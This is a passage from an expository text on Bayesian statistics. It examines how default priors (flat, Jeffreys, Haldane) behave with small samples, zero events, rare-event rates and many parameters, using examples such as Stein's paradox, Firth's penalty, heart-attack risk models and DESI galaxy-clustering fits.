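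The theorem does not give a sample size at which this happens. The survey of attractive parents had 3,000 people, but it was small compared with the evidence already available from birth records. With a formal prior, the difficulty is that there is no earlier knowledge to compare the sample with. Two cases show when a sample is too small for a formal prior.

### A mean from three measurements

The blood pressure example assumed a known standard deviation. With only a few patients, the analyst must also estimate σ, and the prior on σ affects the interval for μ. Jeffreys's general rule gives 1/σ² for the mean and standard deviation together, but he replaced it with 1/σ. *Bayesian approach to the Student's t-test based on the B-FBST* (2026) works through the calculation with the prior Jeffreys preferred, but writes it as 1/σ² because it takes the variance as the unknown. Anyone who reads "the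 prior 1/σ²" therefore has to check whether it is on the standard deviation or the variance scale.

Let s be the sample standard deviation and S the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean. Multiplying the likelihood by the preferred prior and integrating over μ leaves a density for the variance proportional to

(σ²)^(−(n+1)/2) exp(−S/(2σ²))

Averaging over this uncertainty in the variance turns the normal distribution for μ into Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus t × s/√n, the same as the textbook confidence interval.

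The general rule multiplies the prior by another factor of 1/σ. A measurement exactly equal to the true mean would contribute the same factor to the likelihood, so the general rule in effect adds one imaginary measurement with no error. This favors smaller values of σ, which narrows the interval for μ. The table gives the distance from the sample mean to either end of the 95% interval.

| Measurements | Prior 1/σ | Prior 1/σ² | How much wider the first interval is |
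|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 s | 2.15 s | 318% |
| 3 | 2.48 s | 1.50 s | 66% |
| 5 | 1.24 s | 1.03 s | 21% |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 0.67 s | 7% |
| 30 | 0.373 s | 0.367 s | 2% |

Suppose three patients take a drug and their blood pressures fall by 4, 8 and 12, so the mean fall is 8 and the sample standard deviation is 4. The prior 1/σ gives a 95% credible interval for the mean fall from −2 to 18, and the prior 1/σ² gives one from 2 to 14. Only the second interval excludes zero.

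The prior 1/σ gives better coverage than 1/σ². In repeated trials with three patients, the 95% interval from 1/σ contains the true mean 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the interval from 1/σ².

Even the better prior leaves out information that most clinics have. If earlier patients had shown that σ is about 10, the interval would be 8 ± 11 whatever the spread among the new patients. A spread of 4 or less would then be partly luck, and would occur in about 15% of samples of three. If the three falls had been −8, 8 and 24, s would have been 16, and the prior 1/σ would have given 8 ± 40, a range that includes effects no drug has.

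Kass and Wasserman distrust formal priors in small samples, but think these priors may still help an analyst who is unsure whether a sample is large. A quick check is to compare the intervals that two such priors give. Here the intervals differ by 2% with 30 measurements, which are probably enough for this question, and by 66% with three, which are probably too few.

### No recoveries in ten patients

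Suppose the clinic tries a treatment on ten patients and none recovers. The upper limit in the table is the value that p lies below with posterior probability 0.95.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 11) | 0.083 | 0.238 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(1/2, 10.5) | 0.045 | 0.171 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | Beta(0, 10), improper | none | none |

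The flat prior's limit is easy to check because, under Beta(1, 11), the probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)^11, which equals 0.05 when x is 0.238. The Jeffreys limit has to be computed numerically.

A Beta(c, c) prior with a tiny c, which approximates the Haldane prior, hardly affects the estimate when both outcomes have occurred but can dominate it when only one has. Zhu and Lu point out that the posterior mean approaches the observed rate as c shrinks to zero, and by this natural standard the Haldane prior looks the least influential of the three. But when c is tiny, Beta(c, c) also puts nearly all its mass next to p = 0 and p = 1. If the clinic avoids the improper posterior by using Beta(0.001, 0.001), it will be 95% certain after ten failures that the treatment works for fewer than one patient in 10²³.

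If none of n patients recovers, the relative difference between the posterior means under the flat and Jeffreys priors grows with n. The means are 1/(n + 2) and 0.5/(n + 1) respectively, so their ratio is 2(n + 1)/(n + 2), which rises towards 2.

| Data | Mean, flat prior | Mean, Jeffreys prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0.083 | 0.045 | 1.83 |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 1.33 |
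| 10 in 1,000 | 0.0110 | 0.0105 | 1.05 |

In the posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), the a + b imaginary patients soon become negligible beside n, but the a imaginary recoveries become negligible only when the number of actual recoveries, k, is much larger than a. Kerman (2011) stresses in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that this is true at every sample size. For a rare event, the relevant amount of data is therefore the number of events.

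This does not contradict the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which fixes p above zero and lets n grow until events become plentiful. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, this requires many tens of thousands of patients. With fewer patients, the true value of p is effectively at the edge of its range.

### A newborn's positive test

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The probability that Casey had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive.

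If an event has not occurred in n trials, the "rule of three" gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper confidence limit for its probability, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 0.05. Bayes' theorem gives very different answers with different estimates of the false-positive rate.

| Source of the false-positive rate | Rate | Probability that the baby has the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 0.00023 | 0.02 |
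| Posterior mean, flat prior | 0.000077 | 0.05 |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | 0.000038 | 0.09 |
| Observed rate | 0 | 1 |

Data from thirteen thousand babies had not narrowed the gap between the flat and Jeffreys priors' results at all. People use the rule of three to be cautious, but it gives the lowest probability of disease, so it is not cautious for the baby. Winkler and his co-authors therefore recommend reporting what one knows and keeping the whole posterior rather than choosing a worst case early in the calculation. They based their own prior, Beta(1, 999), on what they knew about the test, and it gave a probability of disease of 0.053.

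Winkler and colleagues also discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have taken the new one without a reaction. The 95% upper limit on the new agent's risk is 1.8% under the flat prior and 1.1% under the Jeffreys prior. Both priors give a probability of one half that the agent causes serious reactions in more than half of patients, which no radiologist would believe. Winkler and colleagues instead propose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%. These two judgements give Beta(0.042, 27.96), and the 95% upper limit after 167 patients is then 0.11%.

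An informative prior still requires a judgement about its strength. Under Beta(0.042, 27.96), the next patient's risk is 0.022%. A prior with the same mean but one imaginary reaction in 667 imaginary patients would give a risk of 0.12%, more than five times as high. An expert might find it hard to say which prior better describes her beliefs, but someone still has to choose the number of imaginary reactions.

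### The dispute over zero events

Statisticians who want a formal prior disagree about which one suits zero events. *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) addresses this case. According to Kerman, it criticises beta priors with a parameter below 1, especially one near zero, using examples in which the prior seems to affect the posterior too much. The Jeffreys density is infinite at p = 0, so it moves the posterior further toward 0 when the data already favour small p. Before any data, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.35 that all ten patients will have the same outcome, compared with 0.18 under the flat prior.

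The same three authors supported the flat prior again in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009). In the abstract of a 2013 talk, published by the mathematics research centre CARMA, Tuyl preferred the flat prior to the one that Berger and Bernardo recommend if the aim is to "let the data speak for themselves". He made a similar case for experiments with more than two possible outcomes in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017). He found that a proposed "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some outcomes have not occurred, and that there is no need to depart from the flat prior, which Jeffreys had proposed for that model.

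Kerman replies that the flat prior can be too informative as well. After one event in 40 trials, it gives a probability of 0.73 that the true rate is higher than the observed one. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.57 and the Haldane prior 0.37. He proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which gives 0.51 here and a probability close to one half at every sample size, provided at least one event and one non-event have occurred. With zero events, this standard cannot distinguish between priors, because every possible rate is at least as high as the observed rate of zero. Kerman accepts that the prior then determines how far above zero the posterior lies.

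The flat prior has better coverage for upper limits in small samples, and the Jeffreys prior has better coverage for lower limits. If none of ten patients recovers, the 95% upper limit on the recovery rate is 0.171 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.238 under the flat prior. When the true rate is just above that limit, the limit is too low in every trial without a recovery, which happens in 15% of trials for the Jeffreys prior and 7% for the flat prior. If one patient recovers, the 95% lower limit is 0.033 under the flat prior and 0.018 under the Jeffreys prior. When the true rate is just below that limit, the limit is too high in every trial with at least one recovery, which happens in 29% of trials for the flat prior and 17% for the Jeffreys prior. The flat prior is therefore safer for a clinic that fears overlooking a side effect, and the Jeffreys prior is safer for one that fears exaggerating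 it. That is a good reason to choose between them, but it concerns which error is worse and has little to do with ignorance.

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, take the disagreement as a reason to doubt both priors, since two expressions of the same ignorance should give the same answer to the same data. Their own method uses no prior and gives ranges of probability, as Walley's does. After ten successes in ten trials, its 95% confidence set for the success rate runs from 0.733 to 1, so by symmetry ten failures would give 0 to 0.267. Its conclusions about particular hypotheses are weaker than those from a prior. The flat prior gives a probability of 0.29 that the rate lies between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas their method only bounds that probability between 0 and 0.42.

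### Cutting time into trials

Many rare events have no natural number of trials. For example, a radiation detector may run for an hour and record nothing. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) studied several flat and reference priors for this case and preferred one based on maximum entropy. Similarly, a region may go ten years without an earthquake. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) use this example in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* to show what goes wrong with the rule of succession.

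Suppose a seismologist counts a decade without an earthquake as one trial. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/3 for an earthquake in the next decade. If her assistant counts the same decade as ten one-year trials, the probability of ten more quiet years is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, so the probability of an earthquake is 10/21. In general, dividing the decade into N equal trials gives a probability of N/(2N + 1).

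| Length of one trial | Probability of a quiet decade before any data | Probability of an earthquake in the next decade, after a quiet one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| One year | 1/11 | 0.48 |
| One month | 1/121 | 0.498 |
| Shorter and shorter | approaches 0 | approaches 0.5 |

The two seismologists have the same records but different priors. Before any records are seen, a flat prior on the yearly probability makes a quiet decade unlikely, and a flat prior on the monthly probability makes it very unlikely. Similarly, the answer given by the principle of indifference depended on how the possibilities were listed.

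Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to drop the trials and assume that earthquakes occur at an unknown constant rate λ, independently of one another. They require a prior that stays the same when the unit of time changes, which gives 1/λ, as in Jaynes's argument about watches. After S events in a time T, the probability of no event during a further time t is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

When S is zero, this formula gives a probability of 1 that the event will never happen. The posterior is improper, for the same reason that the Haldane prior failed when there were no recoveries. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one "virtual" event, which makes the probability of a quiet period T/(T + t). After a quiet decade, the probability of an earthquake in the next decade is then one half, the limit the assistant would approach by slicing time ever more finely.

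They support the virtual event with two derivations. The first is that limit of the rule of succession. The second is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours sequences a short computer program can produce. The simplified form gives a wait of k steps a probability proportional to 1/k², because a simple code for the number k takes about 2 log₂ k binary digits. A flat prior on λ implies the same distribution of waiting times, so both derivations lead to the same prior. A more compact code for k would make long waits more probable.

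Independence from the unit of time does not fix the number of virtual events, c. Any prior proportional to λ^(c − 1) is independent of the unit if the two analysts' priors need only be proportional. After a record of length T with no events, it gives a probability of (1 + t/T)^(−c) that the next period of length t is also quiet. The probability of an event in the next equal period is then 0.50 for the flat prior (c = 1), 0.29 for the Jeffreys prior (c = 1/2) and 0.21 for Kerman's corresponding prior for rates (c = 1/3). Sevilla and Erdil have made a real improvement by removing the dependence on slicing, but the answer still depends on the chosen number of virtual events.

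### When the record starts

With no events, the estimate also depends heavily on T. The time-invariant rule gives a probability of 0.5 for an event in the next decade if the record covers ten years, 0.09 if it covers a century and 0.01 if it covers a millennium. For an earthquake, T might be the time since a seismograph was installed. For an event that has never happened anywhere, the analyst has to decide when it first became possible, and several dates are often plausible.

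The start date matters less once the record contains a few events. If the record begins with the first known event, Sevilla and Erdil leave that event out of the count, because the record was certain to contain it. They apply the time-invariant rule to Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, forecasting from 2022 to the start of 2030. Starting from the latest earthquake, in 2015, the probability of another is 52%. Starting from 2010, with three earthquakes, it is 62%, and starting from 1906, with 14, it is 56%. The rule of succession with monthly trials gives 76% for the record from 2010. With yearly trials it gives about 60% for the record from 1906, much closer to the time-invariant rule's 56%.

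Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Tom Davidson similarly argues in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the original rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives an event a 50% probability in the first period, before any observations. He recommends choosing a lower first-period probability based on comparable cases or common sense, then updating as usual. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the method to artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, he treated each calendar year from 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

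Suppose that regions similar to the earthquake region have about one earthquake a century. The prior Beta(1, 99) gives a probability of 0.01 for the first year. After ten quiet years, the probability of an earthquake in the next decade is 0.08, compared with 0.48 under the rule of succession with yearly trials, which uses the prior Beta(1, 1). After a thousand quiet years, the two priors would give 0.009 and 0.010, because each contains one imaginary earthquake and the observed quiet years far outnumber the imaginary ones.

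Davidson argues that the number of imaginary events makes little difference if the first-period probability is small. This holds only while the record is short. Beta(0.5, 49.5), which assumes half an imaginary earthquake, and Beta(1, 99), which assumes one, both give a first-year probability of 1 in 100. After ten quiet years, they give 1 in 120 and 1 in 110 for the eleventh. After a thousand quiet years, they give 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 1,100, a difference of nearly a factor of two, as in the zero-recovery example.

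### Could it be impossible?

None of these priors allows for the possibility that the event cannot happen, because a continuous prior gives zero probability to any single value, including p = 0, and no data can raise it. In 1932 Haldane proposed a prior that puts half its mass on p = 0 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. After n trials without an event, the probability that p is 0 is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability of an event on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)². For ten patients without a recovery, these are 0.92 and 0.007. The flat prior gives the next patient a 0.083 probability of recovery, twelve times as high.

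The prior probability of one half is a further assumption, and it can't be fully tested with a long record. Martin and colleagues recall the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that if two hypotheses both imply the evidence, the evidence doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. For example, "there are no exceptions" and "there are no exceptions among the first billion cases, but there are some later" both imply a billion cases without an exception.

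In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture holds for every limit up to 906,150,256 but fails at 906,150,257. If each limit counted as a trial, Haldane's rule applied to the limits before the failure would give odds of about 900 million to one that the conjecture has no exceptions.

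## Many unknowns and few observations

With a single unknown, formal priors usually differ by about the weight of one observation, and more data make up the difference unless the event is very rare. More data no longer provide this protection if each new observation adds a new unknown. A prior can then be vague about each unknown separately but almost certain about a quantity calculated from all of them.

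### One hundred drugs that do nothing

Charles Stein published the standard example in 1959. Suppose a laboratory measures the effect of each of 100 drugs once, with a standard error of 1. Let θ₁ to θ₁₀₀ be the true effects and x₁ to x₁₀₀ the measurements. A flat prior works well for any one drug. The posterior is a normal distribution centered on the measurement with standard deviation 1, and its 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage. But the laboratory wants to know the sum of the squared effects, ξ = θ₁² + … + θ₁₀₀², which measures the overall size of the drugs' effects, whether helpful or harmful.

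Suppose none of the drugs does anything, so ξ is 0. The measurements are then pure noise, and their squares add up to about 100. Under the posterior, each θᵢ equals xᵢ plus an independent error eᵢ with standard deviation 1, so

ξ = Σxᵢ² + 2Σxᵢeᵢ + Σeᵢ²

The first sum is about 100, the middle one averages zero and the last averages 100. The posterior for ξ has a mean near 200 and a standard deviation of about 24, so the true value is eight standard deviations below the mean. Noise makes the measurements larger in magnitude than the true effects, so it is sensible to subtract 100 from Σxᵢ², but the flat prior adds 100.

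This happens because a flat prior on 100 effects gives each region mass in proportion to its volume, and doubling the radius of a ball around zero multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Nearly all the mass therefore lies far from zero. The flat prior implies a density for ξ proportional to ξ⁴⁹, which nobody would choose to express ignorance about ξ.

The table shows the results when all 100 drugs have effects of the same size. The last column gives the share of repeated experiments in which ξ lies above its 95% lower limit.

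| True size of each effect | True ξ | Typical posterior mean and standard deviation of ξ | Coverage of the 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 ± 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 ± 32 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,100 ± 65 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,200 ± 201 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 90,000 | 90,200 ± 600 | 0.91 |

The posterior mean is 200 too high in every row, and this error is harmless only when the posterior standard deviation is much larger than 200. With n drugs, the error is 2n and the standard deviation is about 2√ξ for large effects, so ξ must be much larger than n². According to Kass and Wasserman, Stein proved that the coverage tends to zero as n grows if ξ grows more slowly than n², and Pinkham showed in 1966 that coverage and posterior probability agree in the limit if ξ grows faster than n². For 100 drugs, the typical effect would have to be far more than ten standard errors, which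 is large enough to detect with little statistical analysis.

Plante (1984), in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example*, weakened the argument from coverage. When n is large enough, the same set of values from one sample can belong both to a procedure with coverage close to 0 and to another with coverage close to 1, so a procedure's poor coverage does not necessarily make a particular interval unreasonable. But the flat prior's result looks wrong even if we ignore coverage. Squared measurements that add up to 100 are what 100 useless drugs would typically produce, yet the posterior gives that explanation almost no probability.

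How misleading this posterior is depends on the quantity being estimated. For the average effect of the 100 drugs, it has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exact coverage. But for the largest effect it is typically centred near 3.5, although no true effect is above 0. Kass and Wasserman warn that a prior chosen to correct the answer for ξ might still overwhelm the data on the largest effect.

### Wide proper priors and Stein's shrinkage

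Efron (1978), in *Controversies in the Foundations of Statistics*, described a smaller version with ten means, in which the squared measurements add up to 12. If the squares of the true means add up to 40 or less, the squared measurements have the larger total in more than 75% of experiments, so it seems a good bet that the true total is below 12. But the flat prior gives a probability of 0.90 that it is above 12. Efron concluded that the flat prior "isn't flat at all", because it pushes the means away from any point chosen in advance.

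Efron also stressed that a wide proper prior can overwhelm the data in the same way. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 looks vague for any one drug. But 100 independent priors of this kind imply a 95% probability that ξ lies between about 7,400 and 13,000. The table shows the results for several priors when the squared measurements of the 100 drugs add up to 100.

| Standard deviation of the prior on each effect | 95% prior range for ξ | Posterior mean and standard deviation of ξ |
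|---|---|---|
| Infinite (flat) | none | 200 ± 24 |
| 10 | 7,400 to 13,000 | 197 ± 24 |
| 1 | 74 to 130 | 75 ± 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |

Each proper prior in the table puts nearly all its probability on a narrow range of ξ, and the answer depends on which prior the laboratory picks. The measurements contain evidence about which prior is reasonable. If the effects had a standard deviation of 10, the squared measurements would add up to about 10,100 instead of 100. An analyst who fixes the standard deviation in advance cannot use this evidence.

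Stein's best-known result uses it. As with the default priors built from past studies, if the effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance a, the best estimate is the measurement multiplied by 1 − 1/(a + 1). The measurements have variance a + 1, so with n drugs their squares add up to about n(a + 1), and the laboratory can replace 1/(a + 1) with (n − 2)/Σxⱼ². This gives the James–Stein estimator:

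estimate of θᵢ = (1 − (n − 2)/Σxⱼ²) xᵢ

For the 100 useless drugs, the James–Stein estimator reduces every measurement to 2% of its size. Stein and Willard James proved that, with three or more means, its expected total squared error is smaller than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true means are. The raw measurements are the posterior means under the flat prior, so the flat prior's estimates always have a larger expected error than the James–Stein estimates. If all 100 effects are zero, the expected total error falls from 100 to 2, but if each effect is 10, it falls only to 99.

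The guarantee applies to the total error across all drugs, so the error for a single drug can increase. Suppose 99 drugs do nothing and one has an effect of 10. The squared measurements add up to about 200, and the formula roughly halves every measurement. The total error falls from 100 to about 50, but the estimated effect of the one useful drug is about 5. A laboratory searching for a single good drug should therefore not apply the formula automatically. A hierarchical model extends the idea behind the formula by treating the spread of the effects as unknown, which requires a prior for that spread, the subject of the next section.

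### Two hundred hospitals on the log-odds scale

Independent vague priors cause similar trouble on a transformed scale. Suppose 200 hospitals each treat two patients, and an analyst gives each hospital's log-odds of recovery a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Each prior puts about 65% probability on log-odds more than 4.6 from zero, which means a recovery rate below 1% or above 99%. Together, the priors give a 95% probability that between about 116 and 142 of the 200 hospitals have recovery rates this extreme.

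Two patients per hospital are too few to correct this.

| Recoveries among a hospital's two patients | Next patient's probability of recovery, normal prior on log-odds | Same, flat prior on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

If the true recovery rate is 50% at every hospital, chance alone will give about 50 hospitals no recoveries and about 50 hospitals two. The analyst with the "vague" prior on log-odds will report that the first group is terrible and the second is excellent, although all 100 hospitals are identical. For each hospital with two recoveries, she will give a 70% probability that it cures more than 99% of its patients.

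### Twenty-six decay rates

Jeffreys's rule avoids the dependence on scale, but it can fail badly when there are many unknowns. Abbott and Machta tested it on a model of a radioactive source that contains several elements with different decay rates. A detector measures the total radiation at 26 times, and the decay rates are the unknowns. They fitted models with 1 to 26 rates to the same 26 observations, each with the same amount of noise. Extra rates hardly change what the model can predict, because the sum of many decaying curves looks much like the sum of three.

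The Jeffreys prior spreads its mass evenly by volume, with distance measured by how well the data distinguish parameter values. In this model, a few directions are long enough to contain many distinguishable values, and the rest are shorter than one standard error. The data cannot locate a point along a short direction, but the length of that direction still multiplies the volume. The prior therefore puts most of its mass where the short directions are longest.

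Abbott and Machta illustrate the effect with a cone that has one long direction and 25 thin ones, which widen steadily along its length. The Jeffreys prior for the position θ along the cone is proportional to θ²⁵, much as the flat prior on 100 effects was proportional to ξ⁴⁹. If a measurement with standard error 1 gives θ = 10, the posterior is centred on about 12.

The Jeffreys prior does worse on the decay models than on the cone. With three rates, its posterior fits the data reasonably well. With 26 rates, the posterior lies more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, and a million random draws from the prior all fall in one small region of possible predictions. The expected information from all 26 measurements is less than one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide.

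Abbott and Machta compared this with the discrete prior they recommend for the data actually planned. Once the model has more than three rates, adding more barely changes that prior's expected information, and its posterior stays close to the data. A log-normal prior on each rate, a common choice for positive quantities, performs better than the Jeffreys prior when there are many rates, but it also gets worse as the number grows.

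The discrete prior maximises expected information by definition, so the distance between the posterior and the data is a fairer test. The Jeffreys prior fails that test by too wide a margin to dismiss. The result may also extend beyond decay curves. Abbott and Machta score each prior's worst-case bias, which is the most it counts against any prediction the model could make. For the Jeffreys prior this was about 14 bits in an enzyme model with three rate constants and 28 bits in one with eight.

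Collecting more data is not always realistic. Some parameter combinations in scientific models matter 10⁻¹⁰ times as much as the most important one, and Abbott and Machta calculate that detecting them would require repeating the experiment 10²⁰ times. But their prior is hard to compute. It also changes with the planned amount of data, so Lindley's objection to Jeffreys applies to it even more strongly.

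### Firth's penalty

The Jeffreys prior has a much better record in logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum of predictors. The usual method, maximum likelihood, fails when the predictors separate the two outcomes perfectly. If all four treated patients recover, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the log-odds increase, so the estimate is infinite. In 1993 David Firth proposed multiplying the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior and taking the peak of the product. For four recoveries in four patients, the product is proportional to p^4.5 (1 − p)^0.5, where p is the probability of recovery. It peaks at p = 0.9, which gives log-odds of 2.2.

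According to *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz, 2024), with a fixed number of predictors, the bias of Firth's penalised estimates shrinks like 1/n², whereas the bias of maximum likelihood normally shrinks like 1/n. Kosmidis and Firth proved in 2021 that these estimates are always finite, provided no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others.

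Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz also simulated settings with 2,000 observations and up to about 1,100 predictors. Firth's estimates were about the right size on average where maximum likelihood gives finite estimates, but too small where it does not. Their fitted formula implies that, with 1,000 predictors, 2,000 patients and true log-odds that vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5, the estimated coefficients are about 40% of their true size. They propose, as a conjecture, dividing the estimates by this factor, and simulations support the correction.

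Two differences help to explain why the Jeffreys prior works better here than in the decay models. In logistic regression the information is greatest when predicted probabilities are near one half, so the prior makes extreme estimates less extreme, which usually helps in small samples. Firth also takes the peak of the posterior instead of averaging over it, so a large volume of poorly fitting parameter values cannot outweigh a small volume of good ones. But low bias does not guarantee the smallest error. The raw measurements of the 100 drugs were unbiased, and the James–Stein estimator still had a smaller total error.

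### Predicting deaths after a heart attack

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, tested priors on predictions for individual patients. They used a trial of heart attack treatments with 40,830 patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They repeatedly drew small samples, fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors and scored its predictions on the remaining patients. The score, standardised net benefit, compares treating the patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold with the better of treating everyone and treating no one.

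The study compared four priors on the coefficients: a flat prior, the Jeffreys prior, a log-F prior that gives each predictor's odds ratio a 95% probability of lying between 1/39 and 39, and a normal "ridge" prior whose width comes from the data. For each prior, predictions came either from the single best set of coefficients or from averaging the predicted risk over the posterior. The table gives the scores at a 5% risk threshold.

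| Prior | 250 patients, best coefficients | 250 patients, averaged | 1,000 patients, best coefficients | 1,000 patients, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.192 | 0.223 | 0.260 | 0.263 |
| Jeffreys | 0.216 | 0.222 | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Log-F | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.262 | 0.264 |
| Ridge | 0.202 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.262 |

A sample of 250 patients has about 17 deaths for its seven predictors. At that size, the log-F prior with averaging over the posterior did best. The log-F prior is the only one of the four that sets a limit on plausible effects in advance. With the flat prior, averaging improved the score as much as adding 119 patients would have. By 1,000 patients, or about 70 deaths, the choice of prior hardly mattered.

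The flat prior's intervals were also sound. In separate simulations with only 2.5 events per predictor, its 95% credible intervals for individual risks had 94.5% coverage, compared with 95.5% for the Jeffreys prior and 95.4% for the log-F prior. This is consistent with Stein's example because a patient's log-odds are a weighted sum of the coefficients, and flat priors also gave the right answer for the average of the 100 drug effects.

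The prior can still change a decision about one patient. In an example from Sadatsafavi and Riley, models fitted to the same 500 patients estimated a 61-year-old's risk of death at between 3.2% and 5.0%, a range that includes a plausible treatment threshold of 4%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the flat prior's 95% interval ran from 1.1% to 8.5%.

### Nuisance parameters in a galaxy survey

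Cosmologists have recently run into the volume problem in data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies. They want to estimate the universe's expansion rate today, H₀, and two numbers that describe dark energy and how it changes over time, w₀ and w_a. (If dark energy is constant, w₀ is −1 and w_a is 0.) The model of how galaxies cluster also needs seven nuisance parameters for each sample of galaxies, such as how closely the galaxies follow the underlying matter. The standard analysis gives most of these parameters wide normal priors centred on zero.

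Bonici, Paradiso and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of wide priors on nuisance parameters in *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization*. When they combined the survey data with only weak outside constraints, these priors shifted the posteriors for H₀, w₀ and w_a several standard deviations from the best-fitting values. To see how, suppose two values of w₀ fit equally well, but one allows a range twice as wide for each of seven nuisance parameters. Averaging over wide priors then favours that value by a factor of 2⁷, or 128.

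The analysts first redefined the nuisance parameters. They trained a neural network to predict each parameter's expected value for a given cosmology, then subtracted that value to make the new parameters roughly uncorrelated with the cosmological ones. This moved the estimates about one standard deviation closer to the best fit but did not remove the problem.

A Jeffreys prior on the nuisance parameters worked better. If the data determine these parameters well, the volume of values that fit is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to that square root, so the two factors cancel and the advantage of 128 in the example disappears. With this prior, the 68% intervals for H₀, w₀ and w_a included the best-fitting values. Bonici and colleagues prefer to multiply the Jeffreys prior by the original normal priors,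 because the Jeffreys prior alone left a long tail in the estimated density of dark matter.

A posterior that lies away from the best fit can still be right, since someone who really believed the wide priors should accept it. Better evidence for the remedy is that it recovered the true values from synthetic data. Its results also agreed with those from nuisance priors based on simulated galaxies, and with a non-Bayesian analysis. Once the team added measurements of the cosmic microwave background and of supernovae, all the priors gave consistent results. The estimate of w₀ was then −0.73 ± 0.07, compared with −0.48 and an uncertainty of about 0.3 from the survey with weak outside constraints.

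This success is consistent with the earlier failure with 26 decay rates. The cancellation works when the data constrain the nuisance parameters, and many directions in the decay model were too short for the data to constrain. Bonici and colleagues warn that a Jeffreys prior in many dimensions can bring back unwanted bias.

### When to trust a default

Kass and Wasserman reviewed the known defects of formal priors and judged improper posteriors and hidden effects in problems with many unknowns to be the two most serious in practice. They concluded that it is "dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution" when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters, but still considered Jeffreys's rule and its variants reasonable for large samples. The heart attack predictions and the DESI estimates are consistent with this, since different priors gave different results when data were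 scarce and similar results when data were plentiful.

They also rejected the common advice to replace an improper prior with a very wide proper one. If the proper prior is wide enough to approximate the improper one, its posterior will have the same faults. Trouble with a formal prior is a sign that the data contain little information about some of the unknowns, so any prior must be chosen carefully.

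It can be hard to tell whether a sample is large enough. Kass and Wasserman warn that comparing two default priors, the quick check used earlier for a mean from three measurements, may reveal more about the priors than about the data. In the example of the 100 drugs, a flat prior and a normal prior with standard deviation 10 give 200 and 197 for a quantity whose true value is 0, so their agreement is misleading. Kass and Wasserman conclude that the only completely reliable way to find out how much an informative prior would change the answer is to use one.

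## Variance parameters and default priors: the simulation evidence

The James–Stein estimator shrank the laboratory's 100 measurements by an amount that depended on their spread. A hierarchical model does this more flexibly. It treats the true effects of the groups (which may be drugs, schools or trials) as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimates both from the data. If τ is zero, every group has the same effect, and the best estimate for each is the overall average. If τ is very large, the other groups provide almost no information about any one group, and the best estimate for each is close to its own measurement.

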